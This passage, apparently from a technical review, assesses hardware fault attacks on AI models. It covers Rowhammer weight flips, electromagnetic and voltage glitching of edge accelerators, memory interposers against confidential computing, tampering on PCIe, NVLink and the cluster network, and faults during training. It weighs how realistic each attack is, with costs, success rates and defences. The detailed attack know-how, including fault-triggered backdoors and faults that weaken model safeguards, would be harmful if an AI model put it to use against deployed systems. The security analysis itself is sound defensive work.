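The flip rates also favor the attacker. Lin and colleagues obtained the higher rate with error correction off, after hammering each of four memory banks for 24 hours. An attacker on a shared card would have less time and might not be able to reach every row.

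On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the attacker can't control where the computer stores the weights, which can make the attack look much harder than it is. A computer places data in memory one page at a time. A bit's position within its page is fixed, but the page can go almost anywhere. A page of 4,096 bytes has 32,768 bit positions, and *TFL* reports 5.49 million weak cells. That is about 168 cells per position, half of which flip in the required direction. If the attacker could choose where to put the page, they could flip nearly any single bit in it.

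Such control would not help much at the lowest GPU rate. A 48 GB card with 16 weak cells per gigabyte has about 770, so most positions in a page would have no matching cell anywhere on the card. Complete control is also unrealistic on a busy machine, where other programs constantly request and release memory.

Attacks that need several particular bits are far harder. In *TFL*, changing one answer took as little as one flip, but changing both took at least three. At the higher rate of one flippable cell in 21,000, the chance that all three bits are in flippable cells is (1/21,000)³, or about one in 9 trillion, if the attacker can't control placement. Other combinations of bits might work too, which would improve the odds, but the studies don't report how many there are. The 50 flips that Xu and colleagues used would need either very good control over placement or an enormous number of alternative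 combinations.

### Do simulated attacks amount to a practical threat?

Several of these studies present their attacks as realistic. Almalky and colleagues call theirs practical because the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or data. *TFL* argues that Rowhammer is still a realistic threat because researchers have now flipped bits in DDR5 as well as older memory. Lin, Zheng and colleagues describe Rowhammer as mature and cite its successful use against CPUs and GPUs.

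These arguments show that attackers can flip bits in modern memory, but not that they can flip the bits these studies selected. Almalky and colleagues, for example, assume that existing techniques can flip a bit at a precise location. In most of the other studies, researchers also searched all or much of the model for the most damaging bits, then changed them in software without first checking which ones an attacker could flip in a real memory chip.

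*TFL* came closest to testing this. It set up Rowhammer on an Intel desktop with DDR3 memory, where it found the 5.49 million weak cells, and also tried a DDR4 module, but it doesn't report a model's answers or accuracy after physical flips, or how often an attempt succeeded. DDR3 is also two generations old, and the machine had about one weak cell for every 12,000 bits, a higher rate than on any of the graphics cards in the GPUThor study.

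Lin, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out their attack on hardware. They add that the effort required would depend on where the system stores the model and how reliably an attacker can flip bits. Xu and colleagues mention that some programs save space by moving a mixture-of-experts model's experts in and out of memory, and reloading an expert from a clean copy would erase the flip. This is less of a problem for an attack on the router, because the router is used for every token and so is likely to stay in memory.

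The simulations are still useful to defenders because they show that a model's size doesn't protect it, that a single undetected error can matter, and that shielding one sensitive part isn't enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded the part of Llama-3.1-8B with the most sensitive bits, they still found 18 other bits that could each break the model. But the number of flips in a simulation measures how fragile the model is, and is a poor guide to how much work a real attack would take.

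In a convincing hardware test, researchers would start with an intact language model on an ordinary machine, physically flip the chosen bits, and report the model's answers before and after, along with failed attempts and any unintended flips. *DeepHammer* shows that researchers can adapt an attack to the flips that real memory provides, but its targets were image classifiers with far fewer weights than large language models.

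The page-table attacks on workstation GPUs avoid this problem because they give the attacker ordinary write access to every weight. In that case, the software experiments show fairly realistically what the attacker could do to the model.

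## What does physical access to an edge device expose?

Someone who can open an edge device can reach almost every part that stores, moves or computes with the model. Researchers have bypassed the boot protection of an Nvidia chip found in cars, and have made a commercial AI accelerator misclassify nearly every image until they reloaded its model. There is little published evidence about such attacks on language models, and there appears to be none for several widely sold edge accelerators.

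### Why edge devices are different

Edge devices often sit in shops, cars and homes rather than in secured buildings. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes how running a model locally keeps the user's data on the device but also lets anyone who holds the device inspect the model and interfere with it. The manufacturer may even want to keep the device's owner out, for instance when it sells a robot but keeps control of the software.

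The hardware is also laid out differently. Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, have the CPU and GPU on a single chip (a system-on-chip). *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, the Jetson Orin Nano, with 8 GB of LPDDR memory in two packages, and the AGX Thor, with 128 GB in eight. The CPU and GPU share this memory, so the operating system, weights and activations all sit in the same few packages. Unlike a desktop with a graphics card, a Jetson keeps no second copy of the weights in separate GPU memory.

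Many edge devices lack ECC. LPDDR systems usually have no extra chips for check bits, so ECC would take up part of the memory and slow it down. Some LPDDR chips correct single errors internally, with the same limits as in DDR5.

The chip is easy to reach. On the Orin Nano, a heatsink covers it, but the board still runs without the heatsink if something else cools the chip.

### The exposed parts

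In a survey of AI hardware security, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who can reach only the parts outside a chip, such as the memory and the data bus, from those who can also attack structures inside it. An attacker with physical access to an edge device can often attack both.

Horvath and colleagues trace a model's path through a Jetson. When the device starts the model, the weights travel from a storage drive over PCIe to the chip. The chip's memory controller writes them to memory through the memory interface, the circuits that drive the signals to the memory packages. For each layer, the chip reads the weights back through the same interface, computes, writes the activations to memory and reads them again for the next layer. A fault during loading therefore corrupts the weights for as long as the model stays loaded, while a fault during a later read normally corrupts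 one computation.

| Part | Its job | What a fault could do | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot chain | Checks that software is genuine before running it | Let unapproved software start | Until the next restart, or longer if the attacker can repeat the fault |
| Storage | Keeps the model file | Change the stored weights | Until somebody replaces the file |
| Processor | Does the arithmetic and runs the program | Produce a wrong result or skip an instruction | One computation, unless the device stores the result |
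| Memory interface | Carries weights and activations to and from memory | Deliver or store a wrong value | One computation, or until a reload if the wrong value is stored |
| Memory packages | Hold the loaded weights, activations and KV cache | Change stored data | Until the system rewrites or reloads the data |
| Power supply | Feeds the chip and the memory | Cause errors anywhere on the chip | Usually one computation |

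Storage is different because an attacker who can write to the drive can edit the model file directly, without causing a fault. Fault attacks on storage matter only if the device prevents such edits. Hommes and colleagues cite a test on an FPGA board in which electromagnetic pulses corrupted weights in permanent storage and reduced accuracy by up to 40%.

### An older attack on the boot chain

A device with secure boot starts by running a small program built permanently into the chip. This program checks the digital signature of the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If the operating system also checks the model file, the chain protects the weights, but a fault in the first program undermines every later check.

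Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, attacked this first link on Nvidia's Tegra X2. The chip dates from 2016, and the paper names Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes infotainment systems among its uses. Its permanent boot program contained a hidden loader that Nvidia used for testing. The loader ran any code it received without checking a signature, so Nvidia used fuses, which are one-time switches inside the chip, to disable it in shipped products.

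The researchers briefly disturbed the supply voltage, which made the boot processor open the loader anyway. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges, and they extracted the protected boot program and the keys for decrypting later stages. Once they had found suitable settings, the attack usually worked within two seconds, fast enough for a small circuit hidden in the device to repeat it at every start. They cite a commercial implant for the Nintendo Switch, which uses the previous Tegra generation, as evidence that this is feasible.

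No AI model was involved, but someone who controls the boot process can replace the model and disable any checks on it. If the manufacturer stores a closed model in encrypted form, the attacker might also be able to read it, depending on where the manufacturer keeps the keys.

Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affects the X2 and earlier chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. The attack is therefore weak evidence that a current Jetson is vulnerable, although the researchers did not test Nvidia's claim. Horvath and colleagues did not attack the boot chain of the newer boards.

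### One pulse on the Neural Compute Stick 2

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) is the most detailed public test of a commercial edge accelerator. The stick plugs into a USB port and runs neural networks for image recognition. A computer sends it a model once, then sends images and receives the results. Intel's software doesn't let the computer read the loaded weights back.

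The researchers removed the stick's casing and tested three image classifiers, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11. Without faults, these correctly sorted 72%, 78% and 71% of the test images into 1,000 classes. In each trial, the stick classified 512 images and received one electromagnetic pulse, either while it was working or beforehand, when the model was loaded but idle. The researchers ran 256 trials for each combination of network and timing, 1,536 in all, and reloaded the model after each one.

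They sorted the results into four groups:

- **No effect.** Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal.
- **Small error.** Accuracy changed by between 1 and 50 points.
- **Lasting collapse.** Accuracy fell by more than 50 points and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model.
- **Device failure.** The stick hung, disconnected or reported an error, and needed its power switched off and on.

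| Network | State of the stick | No effect | Small error | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Working | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Working | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | Working | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

Across all the trials, 378 pulses (about 25%) caused a lasting drop in accuracy to below 5%. The stick kept returning results and the software reported no error. A hung device is easier to notice because a program waiting for an answer never gets one.

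The researchers recorded the full output for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the network put every image in the same class, which an operator would soon notice. In the other 10, its answers still varied. They covered about 350 classes, compared with about 640 for the intact network, and matched the intact network's answers for 23% of the images. These figures must come from a separate run, because 512 images can't produce 640 classes. The 23% overlap is also hard to reconcile with an accuracy below 5%, so some collapses may have been less complete than the main results suggest.

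The idle trials matter most for defenders because a device that verified its model only at loading would have missed all of those faults, which came afterwards. Reloading restored normal accuracy every time, so the pulses had done no permanent damage. The researchers could not tell whether the pulses had changed the weights, the program that runs on the stick or the stick's internal settings.

The 18% to 31% range applies only to one small spot on the chip, which the researchers picked because pulses there caused many errors and relatively few crashes. When they tried 2,750 random positions on an idle stick, only three pulses clearly caused a lasting collapse. An attacker would have to find a good spot first, though someone who owns the stick has plenty of time to search. Results at a fixed spot were steady, with 10 of 64 pulses causing a collapse on each of two days.

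All the results come from one stick, so a spot that works on it may not work on another. The study also included no equally long series without pulses, which would have been easy to add and would have shown how often the stick fails by itself. Another cause is unlikely, though, because the collapses were concentrated in particular places.

### Does the choice of network matter?

Kučerák and colleagues argue that builders can make a device more reliable by choosing the right neural network architecture. The two ResNets usually either worked normally or collapsed, whereas VGG-11 often lost only part of its accuracy. The researchers suggest that VGG-11's wide final layers can tolerate some damage, but they couldn't locate the faults precisely enough to test this.

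The networks clearly behave differently, but the results don't show which is safest. VGG-11 had the lowest share of lasting collapses when the stick was working and the highest when it was idle. Its rate of device failures fell from 40% on a working stick to 12% on an idle one, and the researchers have no confirmed explanation. The gap between the two ResNets on a working stick, 24% against 31%, could be chance with 256 trials each.

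How a program uses the device also affects the outcome. In a separate test with ResNet-50, queuing several images at once, as a busy application would, raised device failures on a working stick from about 25% to 48%. A builder would learn more from testing the actual application on the actual device than from a general ranking of networks.

The evidence on number formats is more consistent. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) used electromagnetic faults to test four formats. According to Hommes and colleagues' summary, integers, especially 8-bit ones, withstood a single fault better than 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers. This agrees with the software experiments on language models.

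Kučerák and colleagues present their work as a reliability study, because radiation or electrical interference can cause similar faults by accident. An attacker with a coil could cause the same silent collapse deliberately. *The Fault in Our Chips* (2025), a survey of edge accelerators, argues that deliberate faults make reliability and security harder to separate.

### What researchers have tested on other edge chips

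Hommes and colleagues list 18 physical fault studies on neural-network hardware, including their own. Thirteen used microcontrollers, the small chips that run appliances and sensors, and four used FPGAs. Only one, a short earlier study of the Neural Compute Stick 2, used a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for neural networks. In that study, 21% of the injected faults succeeded.

**Microcontrollers.** Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, used electromagnetic pulses and lasers to make a 32-bit microcontroller skip single instructions, which was enough to cause wrong classifications. Hommes and colleagues used a fault to trigger a backdoor, training a small image classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a particular fault altered its intermediate results. The attack needed no suspicious image, so defences that look for strange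 inputs would not detect it. But the attacker must plant the backdoor before the device reaches its user, for example by tampering with the model in the supply chain.

**FPGAs.** *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) reported the first targeted misclassification of an image network on an FPGA with a single clock glitch. According to Hommes and colleagues, the attack is targeted only in the sense that the attacker can make the network skip a chosen correct class. The attacker can't choose the wrong answer it gives instead. They add that the clock-glitch attacks on FPGAs assume an attacker who knows the circuit design and can alter its internal clock.

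**Unnamed NPUs.** *From Glitches to Leaks*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes faults on a commercial NPU that made it detect objects that weren't there and miss real ones. *Glitching Edge AI*, a training session by van Woudenberg and Velegalati, describes much the same effects from voltage faults and says AI agents can search for suitable settings overnight. Neither account names the chip, and the session description gives no success rate. Both speakers work for Keysight, which sells fault-injection equipment. The results on the Neural Compute Stick make the effect plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

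No physical fault attack on Google's Edge TPU or Hailo's accelerators appears to have been published. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues measured the Edge TPU's electromagnetic emissions to recover its inputs, but they caused no faults. The small NPUs in some newer microcontrollers also seem to be untested, since the microcontroller studies mostly disturbed the ordinary processor core or its memory.

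Tests for accidental faults are sometimes used in place of tests of deliberate attacks. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) reports how often programs failed when researchers exposed the GAP8, a low-power edge chip, to a neutron beam. This test, like other studies of random faults, is a poor guide to a deliberate attack.

### Why encrypted memory still returns wrong weights

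The Jetson Orin and Thor encrypt their memory by default. Someone who reads the memory packages or taps their wires sees only encrypted data. This keeps the weights secret but doesn't let the chip detect changes to the encrypted data.

The boards encrypt memory with AES-XTS in blocks of 16 bytes. If a fault flips a single bit of the ciphertext, each of the 128 bits in that block has about a 50% chance of being wrong after decryption.

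A block holds eight BF16 weights, so one wrong bit replaces eight neighbouring weights with random numbers. Typical weights are well below 2 in magnitude, but half of all possible BF16 values have a magnitude of 2 or more. On average, four of the eight new weights are therefore too large, some of them enormously so, and the chance that all eight stay below 2 is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. In INT8, a block holds 16 weights, which also become random but stay within the format's normal range.

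The chip cannot distinguish a garbled block from a correct one, because any 16 bytes of ciphertext decrypt to some 16 bytes of data. The model program then multiplies the garbled numbers without reporting an error.

An integrity check would close this gap. When writing a block, the chip would compute a short tag from the data, the address and a secret key, and store it too. When reading the block, the chip would recompute the tag and stop if the two didn't match. Horvath and colleagues note that the boards' default encryption doesn't provide this protection. The tags would take up memory and require extra reads, which is a considerable burden for a language model that fills much of the memory and reads its weights for every token.

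Like ECC, such a check would miss errors that arise in the processor itself. Plundervolt got past the protection of Intel's enclaves by causing such errors.

Encryption does make physical fault attacks less precise. Most of the simulated attacks on language models depend on changing one particular bit without changing its neighbours, which a physical fault in encrypted memory can't do. The attacker can choose roughly where the damage falls but not the resulting value, which makes it harder to steer a model towards a specific false answer. Physical faults still weakened the safeguards of small language models in experiments by Horvath and colleagues on these boards.

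### Why not simply edit the model?

People who hold an open-weight model can change it without using a magnetic coil to inject faults. They can fine-tune it, strip out its refusals or download a version with the refusals already removed. On an unprotected device, they can also log in and replace the model file.

Horvath and colleagues assume a device that starts only approved software, protects the model file on disk and has its debugging connections disabled. They acknowledge that if a model's weights are open, an attacker could run an altered copy on other hardware.

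A fault attack gives the owner of a hobbyist's Jetson or a laptop running an open model almost nothing new. Using a fault to crash the device is no more useful, because, as *The Weight of a Bit* points out, an attacker can usually put a device out of service by simpler means, such as cutting its power.

The objection is weaker if the weights never leave the device in readable form. A company might sell a product whose closed model is encrypted in storage and in memory, so the buyer has no copy to edit. A fault could still change how that model behaves without revealing its weights. But there is hardly any evidence for this case. Horvath and colleagues used open models, on developer boards that stood in for locked products. An attacker would have to find a closed model's sensitive places by trial and error on the device itself, and the researchers did not test how well that works.

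When a device acts on the world, an attacker can't get the same effect by altering a copy of its model on a laptop, because a car or a door lock responds only to its own computer. Bittner and colleagues warn that someone who controlled a driving computer could change how the car reacts to people in its path. In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) study voltage faults in drone flight controllers, where a wrong output can make the drone move incorrectly.

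In such cases the victim is often someone other than the attacker, such as a passenger, a bystander or a company that relies on the device. The attacker may have the device only briefly, during a repair for example, so it matters how long a fault lasts. On the Neural Compute Stick, one pulse spoiled every later classification until a reload, and some devices run for weeks without reloading. The attacker would still have to open the casing, bring equipment close to the chip and leave no visible trace. In the laboratory tests, the researchers had the device open on a bench with no time limit.

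## Can data be altered as it moves between chips?

Data can be altered as it moves between chips, at least between a processor and its memory. Researchers have corrupted a language model's data on the way to and from an edge board's memory, duplicated an image classifier's weights as they entered a shared chip, and overwritten encrypted memory in servers. For PCIe, NVLink (Nvidia's fast link between GPUs) and the network between servers, the concern is based mostly on the design of the links. Nvidia's newest platforms encrypt more of this traffic than the Hopper generation does.

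### Why a checksum catches noise but not an attacker

Links between chips run so fast that a few bits arrive wrong even when nothing is broken. The sender therefore adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, and the receiver repeats the calculation. Suppose a packet carries the values 12, 7 and 30, and the checksum is their sum, 49. If noise turns the 7 into 71, the receiver gets 113 instead of 49 and asks for the packet again.

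Someone who controls a device on the path can change the 7 to 71 and the checksum to 113, and the receiver will accept the packet. PCIe, NVLink and the usual cluster networks use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) instead of a sum. A CRC catches many more kinds of error, but its formula is public, so anyone can calculate the right CRC for altered data.

A CRC still protects against crude faults. A 32-bit CRC misses only about one in 4 billion randomly damaged packets. An attacker who scrambles packets with a magnetic pulse will mostly cause retransmissions, which slow the link or break the connection. An attacker who wants to get a wrong weight through needs a device that recalculates the CRC, or a fault that occurs before the sender calculates it or after the receiver checks it.

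An authentication tag works like a checksum calculated with a secret key. A device in the middle doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid tag for altered data. Encryption alone is not a substitute, as the encrypted memory on Jetson boards shows. Nvidia therefore uses AES-GCM, which both encrypts the data and produces a tag (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Both ends count the messages and include the count in the calculation, so a genuine old message fails the check if someone resends it.

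| Link | What travels on it | Usual check | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bus | Everything the processor reads from or writes to memory | ECC bits, where fitted | Someone who can open the machine or supply a memory module |
| PCIe | Weights at loading, prompts, commands to the GPU | CRC and retransmission | Someone who can open the machine or control a device on the path |
| NVLink | Activations, and gradients in training | CRC and retransmission | Someone who can modify the circuit board |
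| Cluster network | Gradients, weights, KV caches | CRC, with retransmission by the network card or software | Someone who controls a cable, a switch or another server |

(Gradients are the corrections that GPUs calculate for each weight during training.)

### Duplicated weights on a shared chip

When a model runs on a CPU or an edge chip, its weights cross the memory bus for every token. ECC memory sends check bits along with the data, so it can also correct a single bit altered in transit. Horvath and colleagues weakened the safeguards of language models on Jetson boards by disturbing traffic on the memory bus with magnetic pulses.

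An attacker may not need physical access. In *Deep-Dup*, Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020) altered weights in a victim's image network on an FPGA that two customers shared. The attacker's part of the chip had no access to the victim's part, but both drew power from the same supply.

The victim's circuit fetched weights from separate memory chips in small packages, one per clock cycle. When the attacker's circuits suddenly drew a lot of power, the voltage fell throughout the chip they shared, and signals slowed. A package then arrived late, and the receiving circuit recorded it twice, the second time in place of the next one. For example, if the packages held the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, duplicating the second would give 0.2, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.7.

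Twenty duplications were enough to make ResNet-50 misclassify every test image of an ostrich, and a single one ruined MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. The attacker had to know when the link was carrying weights rather than images, but didn't need to know the weights themselves, because a search could find damaging positions from the network's outputs alone.

Rakin and colleagues tested six networks on their own prototype. The experiment showed a real fault, but it assumed that several customers could use one FPGA at the same time, which the researchers acknowledge cloud providers did not yet allow. A GPU customer also can't build power-hungry circuits the way an FPGA customer can.

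ECC would probably not have caught these errors, because a duplicated package still has valid check bits and only its position is wrong. To detect them, the receiver would need a check that also covers position. The same gap matters in server memory, even when the processor encrypts that memory.

### Interposers and false memory modules

Confidential computing is meant for cloud customers who don't trust the provider with their data or their model. The processor encrypts the customer's memory with a key that the provider doesn't have. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, while Intel's SGX protects a smaller enclave. The processor also signs an attestation, a statement about the software it has started, which the customer can check before sending a model to the machine.

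In 2024 and 2025, researchers published four attacks on this protection through the memory modules. BadRAM and Battering RAM can change data, while WireTap and TEE.fail only read it.

A memory module reports its size when the computer starts. The BadRAM attack made a module report a false size, so two addresses led to the same memory cells. The attacker could then reach protected memory through the second address, which the processor did not guard. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the attack, says Intel and AMD have since released software fixes.

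Battering RAM gets around those fixes with an interposer between the memory module and its slot. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts and checks its memory, then redirects addresses. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay an older version. The processor decrypts the older version without an error because the encryption doesn't record when data were written.

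The attack is more precise on SGX, where, according to Intel, it gives the attacker arbitrary read and write access to protected memory. An attacker could presumably set a model's weights to chosen values this way, but the demonstration KU Leuven describes extracted sensitive information rather than altering a model.

WireTap and TEE.fail use an interposer that only records memory traffic. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so the researchers could build a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to common values. They used it to recover the keys that processors use to sign attestations. WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and Intel (2025) says that TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5.

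An attack that only reads data can still lead to an altered model, because an attacker who steals a signing key this way can forge an attestation for an unprotected machine. TEE.fail demonstrated GPU workloads running outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's confidential-computing check. A customer who trusted that check could send a model to a machine whose operator was free to edit it.

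| Attack | Effect on data | Access needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Reads and changes | A memory module with false size data, in place when the computer starts | $10 |
| Battering RAM | Reads and changes | An interposer at a DDR4 slot | About $50 |
| WireTap | Reads only | An interposer at a DDR4 slot | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Reads only | An interposer at a DDR5 slot, and control of the operating system kernel | Under $1,000 |

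The prices for BadRAM and Battering RAM come from SecurityWeek (2025), and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives $50 to $1,000 for the Battering RAM and WireTap interposers. At these prices, money is clearly not the obstacle. The attacker has to open a server in a data centre, which rules out most outsiders but not the provider's staff. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives a time of three minutes for TEE.fail. The need to control the kernel also offers little protection against a dishonest provider, who already has that control.

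AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. Both positions are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's white paper, in which Nertney and Mandakolathur list as a goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. Nvidia's GPUs depend on Intel's or AMD's processors to protect the DDR memory.

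A 28-bit authentication code, which TDX can store in the space for ECC bits, may have held better against changes. A commenter on the discussion forum Hacker News quotes a passage, apparently from the Battering RAM paper, stating that a simple interposer can replay the data but not the code stored with it. A more complex interposer could in theory replay both.

### PCIe and GPU confidential computing

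Once the weights have loaded, PCIe carries prompts, generated tokens and a steady stream of commands specifying what the GPU should compute. Engineers often attach analysers to PCIe to test new hardware, and such a device can record everything on an unencrypted link. Changing the data is harder because the device must sit in the path and recalculate the CRC.

Editing the weights in host memory is simpler, so an administrator would alter data moving between chips only if confidential computing blocked access to that memory. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on GPUs since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

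The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver puts an encrypted copy of the data, with a tag, in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches the copy, checks the tag and decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall stops the host from reaching that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues scanned an H100 over PCIe for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and found that 7.94% of the register fields returned a non-zero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what the 1,042 fields in that 0.02% do.

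Gu and colleagues then examined six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found no weakness that would let an attacker choose new weights, but some of the supporting information had no protection:

- **Commands from the driver.** The contents are encrypted, but the markers that show which command comes next are not. An attacker on the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands.
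- **Shared CPU and GPU addresses.** Part of one command queue is exposed, which might let an attacker redirect the GPU to other commands. The GPU checks signatures on the commands, so it should still reject forged ones.
- **Memory wiping.** An attacker could tamper with the signal that tells the driver the GPU has finished erasing old data.
- **Model data.** The weights travel through Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software, and the researchers could not establish how well it protects them.

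Later measurements support the idea that CUDA encrypts large transfers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, moved 8.25 GiB from a newer B200 GPU to the host and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption software. This result covers data leaving the GPU, whereas weights move from the host to the GPU. They also measured only speed and did not test whether the protection could be broken.

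Confidential computing also doesn't address several problems that matter for fault attacks. Gu and colleagues explain that access rules, not encryption, protect the weights in GPU memory because the GPU needs them there in readable form, though Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted. Tags on the encrypted link won't reveal a bit flip inside the GPU's memory or arithmetic units, because the flip doesn't happen on the link. Crashes are also out of scope, since the host can always cut the power, as are attacks that open the GPU's package.

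The virtual machine holds the model before loading and has full control over the GPU. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine, for example through one of the memory attacks above, the GPU's own protections no longer help.

Speed is a common reason for leaving this protection off. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured about 10 GB per second over encrypted PCIe, so a 35 GB model would take about 3.5 seconds to transfer. Each command also took about 12 microseconds longer, which matters more than the transfer time. Well-configured systems lost 1% to 3% of their output, while standard software lost 30% to 40% in some configurations. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance and reports measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5%.

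A newer method encrypts the PCIe link in hardware and lets the GPU access the virtual machine's memory without a shared buffer. It needs support from the processor, the GPU and the software. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026, but that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used shared buffers on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

### NVLink between GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU can run on several, with each GPU holding part of every layer. Each calculates part of a result, and they add the parts together over NVLink. If four GPUs contribute 3, 5, −2 and 4, all of them should continue with 10. If the 4 arrives as 40, they can all continue with 46.

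A lot of data moves over the links between GPUs. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, the GPUs combine results about twice per layer. In 16-bit format, that is 80 × 2 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 MB of results per token. During training, the same links carry gradients, which determine how the weights change.

How well NVLink protects this traffic depends on the generation:

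- **Hopper.** In the mode that joins eight GPUs for one confidential virtual machine, called Protected PCIe, the GPUs encrypt traffic with the CPU but not with one another. NVIDIA says it chose to trust NVLink in this mode because encryption there would slow some workloads down.
- **Blackwell.** The B200 and B300 have encryption hardware in NVLink and support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. The feature arrived after the chips. In NVIDIA Developer Forums' *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not get it to work at first, was told to wait for a later release, and then confirmed it with the version 590 driver.
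- **Vera Rubin.** StorageReview describes the new 72-GPU rack as the first to provide confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every link. This is Nvidia's description of its own product, not the result of an independent test.

A B200 with an older driver may therefore lack the protection that its specifications promise. Operators also have to switch confidential computing on.

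According to an answer in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attacker could compromise the unencrypted traffic on Hopper, but this would be difficult for three reasons. Equipment that can decode NVLink is hard to obtain, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the modification might slow the link or corrupt data, which the user could notice. The last reason is less reassuring about saboteurs, who want to corrupt the data, than about spies, although the CRC would still catch most random damage.

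An attacker might also try to reach one GPU's memory from another GPU over NVLink. According to ACM Queue, a Hopper GPU in confidential mode blocks other GPUs from the protected region of its memory. In Protected PCIe mode, all eight GPUs belong to the same virtual machine, so no other customer shares the link.

Asad and Grunseid describe NVLink encryption on Blackwell as protecting integrity as well as secrecy, but they assumed this rather than testing it. In their measurements, encryption reduced a model's output rate by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. It slowed training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13% because training exchanges more data.

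The claim that data could be altered on PCIe and NVLink therefore rests on how they are designed. Gu and colleagues found exposed control information, and Nvidia concedes that Hopper's NVLink traffic is readable, but neither altered a language model's data in transit. The same reasoning applies to the link between the two chips packaged together in a Blackwell data-centre GPU. An attacker would have to open the package to reach that link and would probably destroy the GPU.

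### The cluster network

Large training runs use many servers, which exchange gradients over a network. When a service answers users, one server may process the prompt and send the KV cache to another server, which writes the answer. Servers also often receive new copies of a model over the network.

Ethernet and InfiniBand, the usual networks between servers, add a CRC to each packet, but neither authenticates ordinary traffic by default. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a request includes a numeric key to a region of another server's memory. On an unencrypted network, an attacker who controls a switch can read that key and may be able to forge a request with it. This link is easier to reach than the others because the attacker doesn't have to open a server.

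Authenticated encryption would block such forgeries. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports Nvidia's claim that its networking software can encrypt traffic end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers but expect confidential computing to be harder there than within a single machine.

Throwhammer, the 2018 Rowhammer attack through RDMA, does not require tampering with packets. An attacker with permission to access a small part of a server's memory sends requests for it at high speed, and the server's network card hammers the memory by carrying them out.

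The required speed is within reach of a fast network. Flipping a bit in DDR3 memory takes about 139,000 row openings within 64 milliseconds, or roughly 2.2 million per second. Fast RDMA cards can handle many more small requests than that, though not every request opens a row.

Checksums, encryption and authentication don't stop Throwhammer because every request is genuine and arrives intact, so the defence has to be in the server. The Throwhammer paper proposes leaving unused rows around the memory that the network can reach, so that any bit flips occur in rows that hold no data. Operators can also limit RDMA to machines they trust, which is easier in a company's own training cluster than in a cloud that rents servers to the public.

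On DDR4 or DDR5, the requests would also have to get past TRR, which requires much more precise timing than a busy network usually allows.

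## Can faults in GPUs corrupt a training run?

Accidental processor faults have disrupted large training runs. Usually the job crashes or the weights change slightly, but in one experiment a faulty server left a fine-tuned model unable to answer any of the test questions. Nobody appears to have published an attack that causes hardware faults while a language model is training, and most attackers with enough access to try would have easier ways to damage the model.

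Training updates the model's weights in repeated steps. In each step, the forward pass computes the model's predictions for some text and a loss, a number that measures how wrong they are. The backward pass computes the gradient, which has one number for each weight and indicates how to change that weight to reduce the loss. In a large run, many workers (single GPUs or groups of them) do this at the same time with different text. They average their gradients, and a program called the optimizer uses the average to update the weights.

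A fault can spread further during training than when a model only answers questions, because one worker's wrong gradient goes into the average that updates the weights on every worker.

### How often hardware fails

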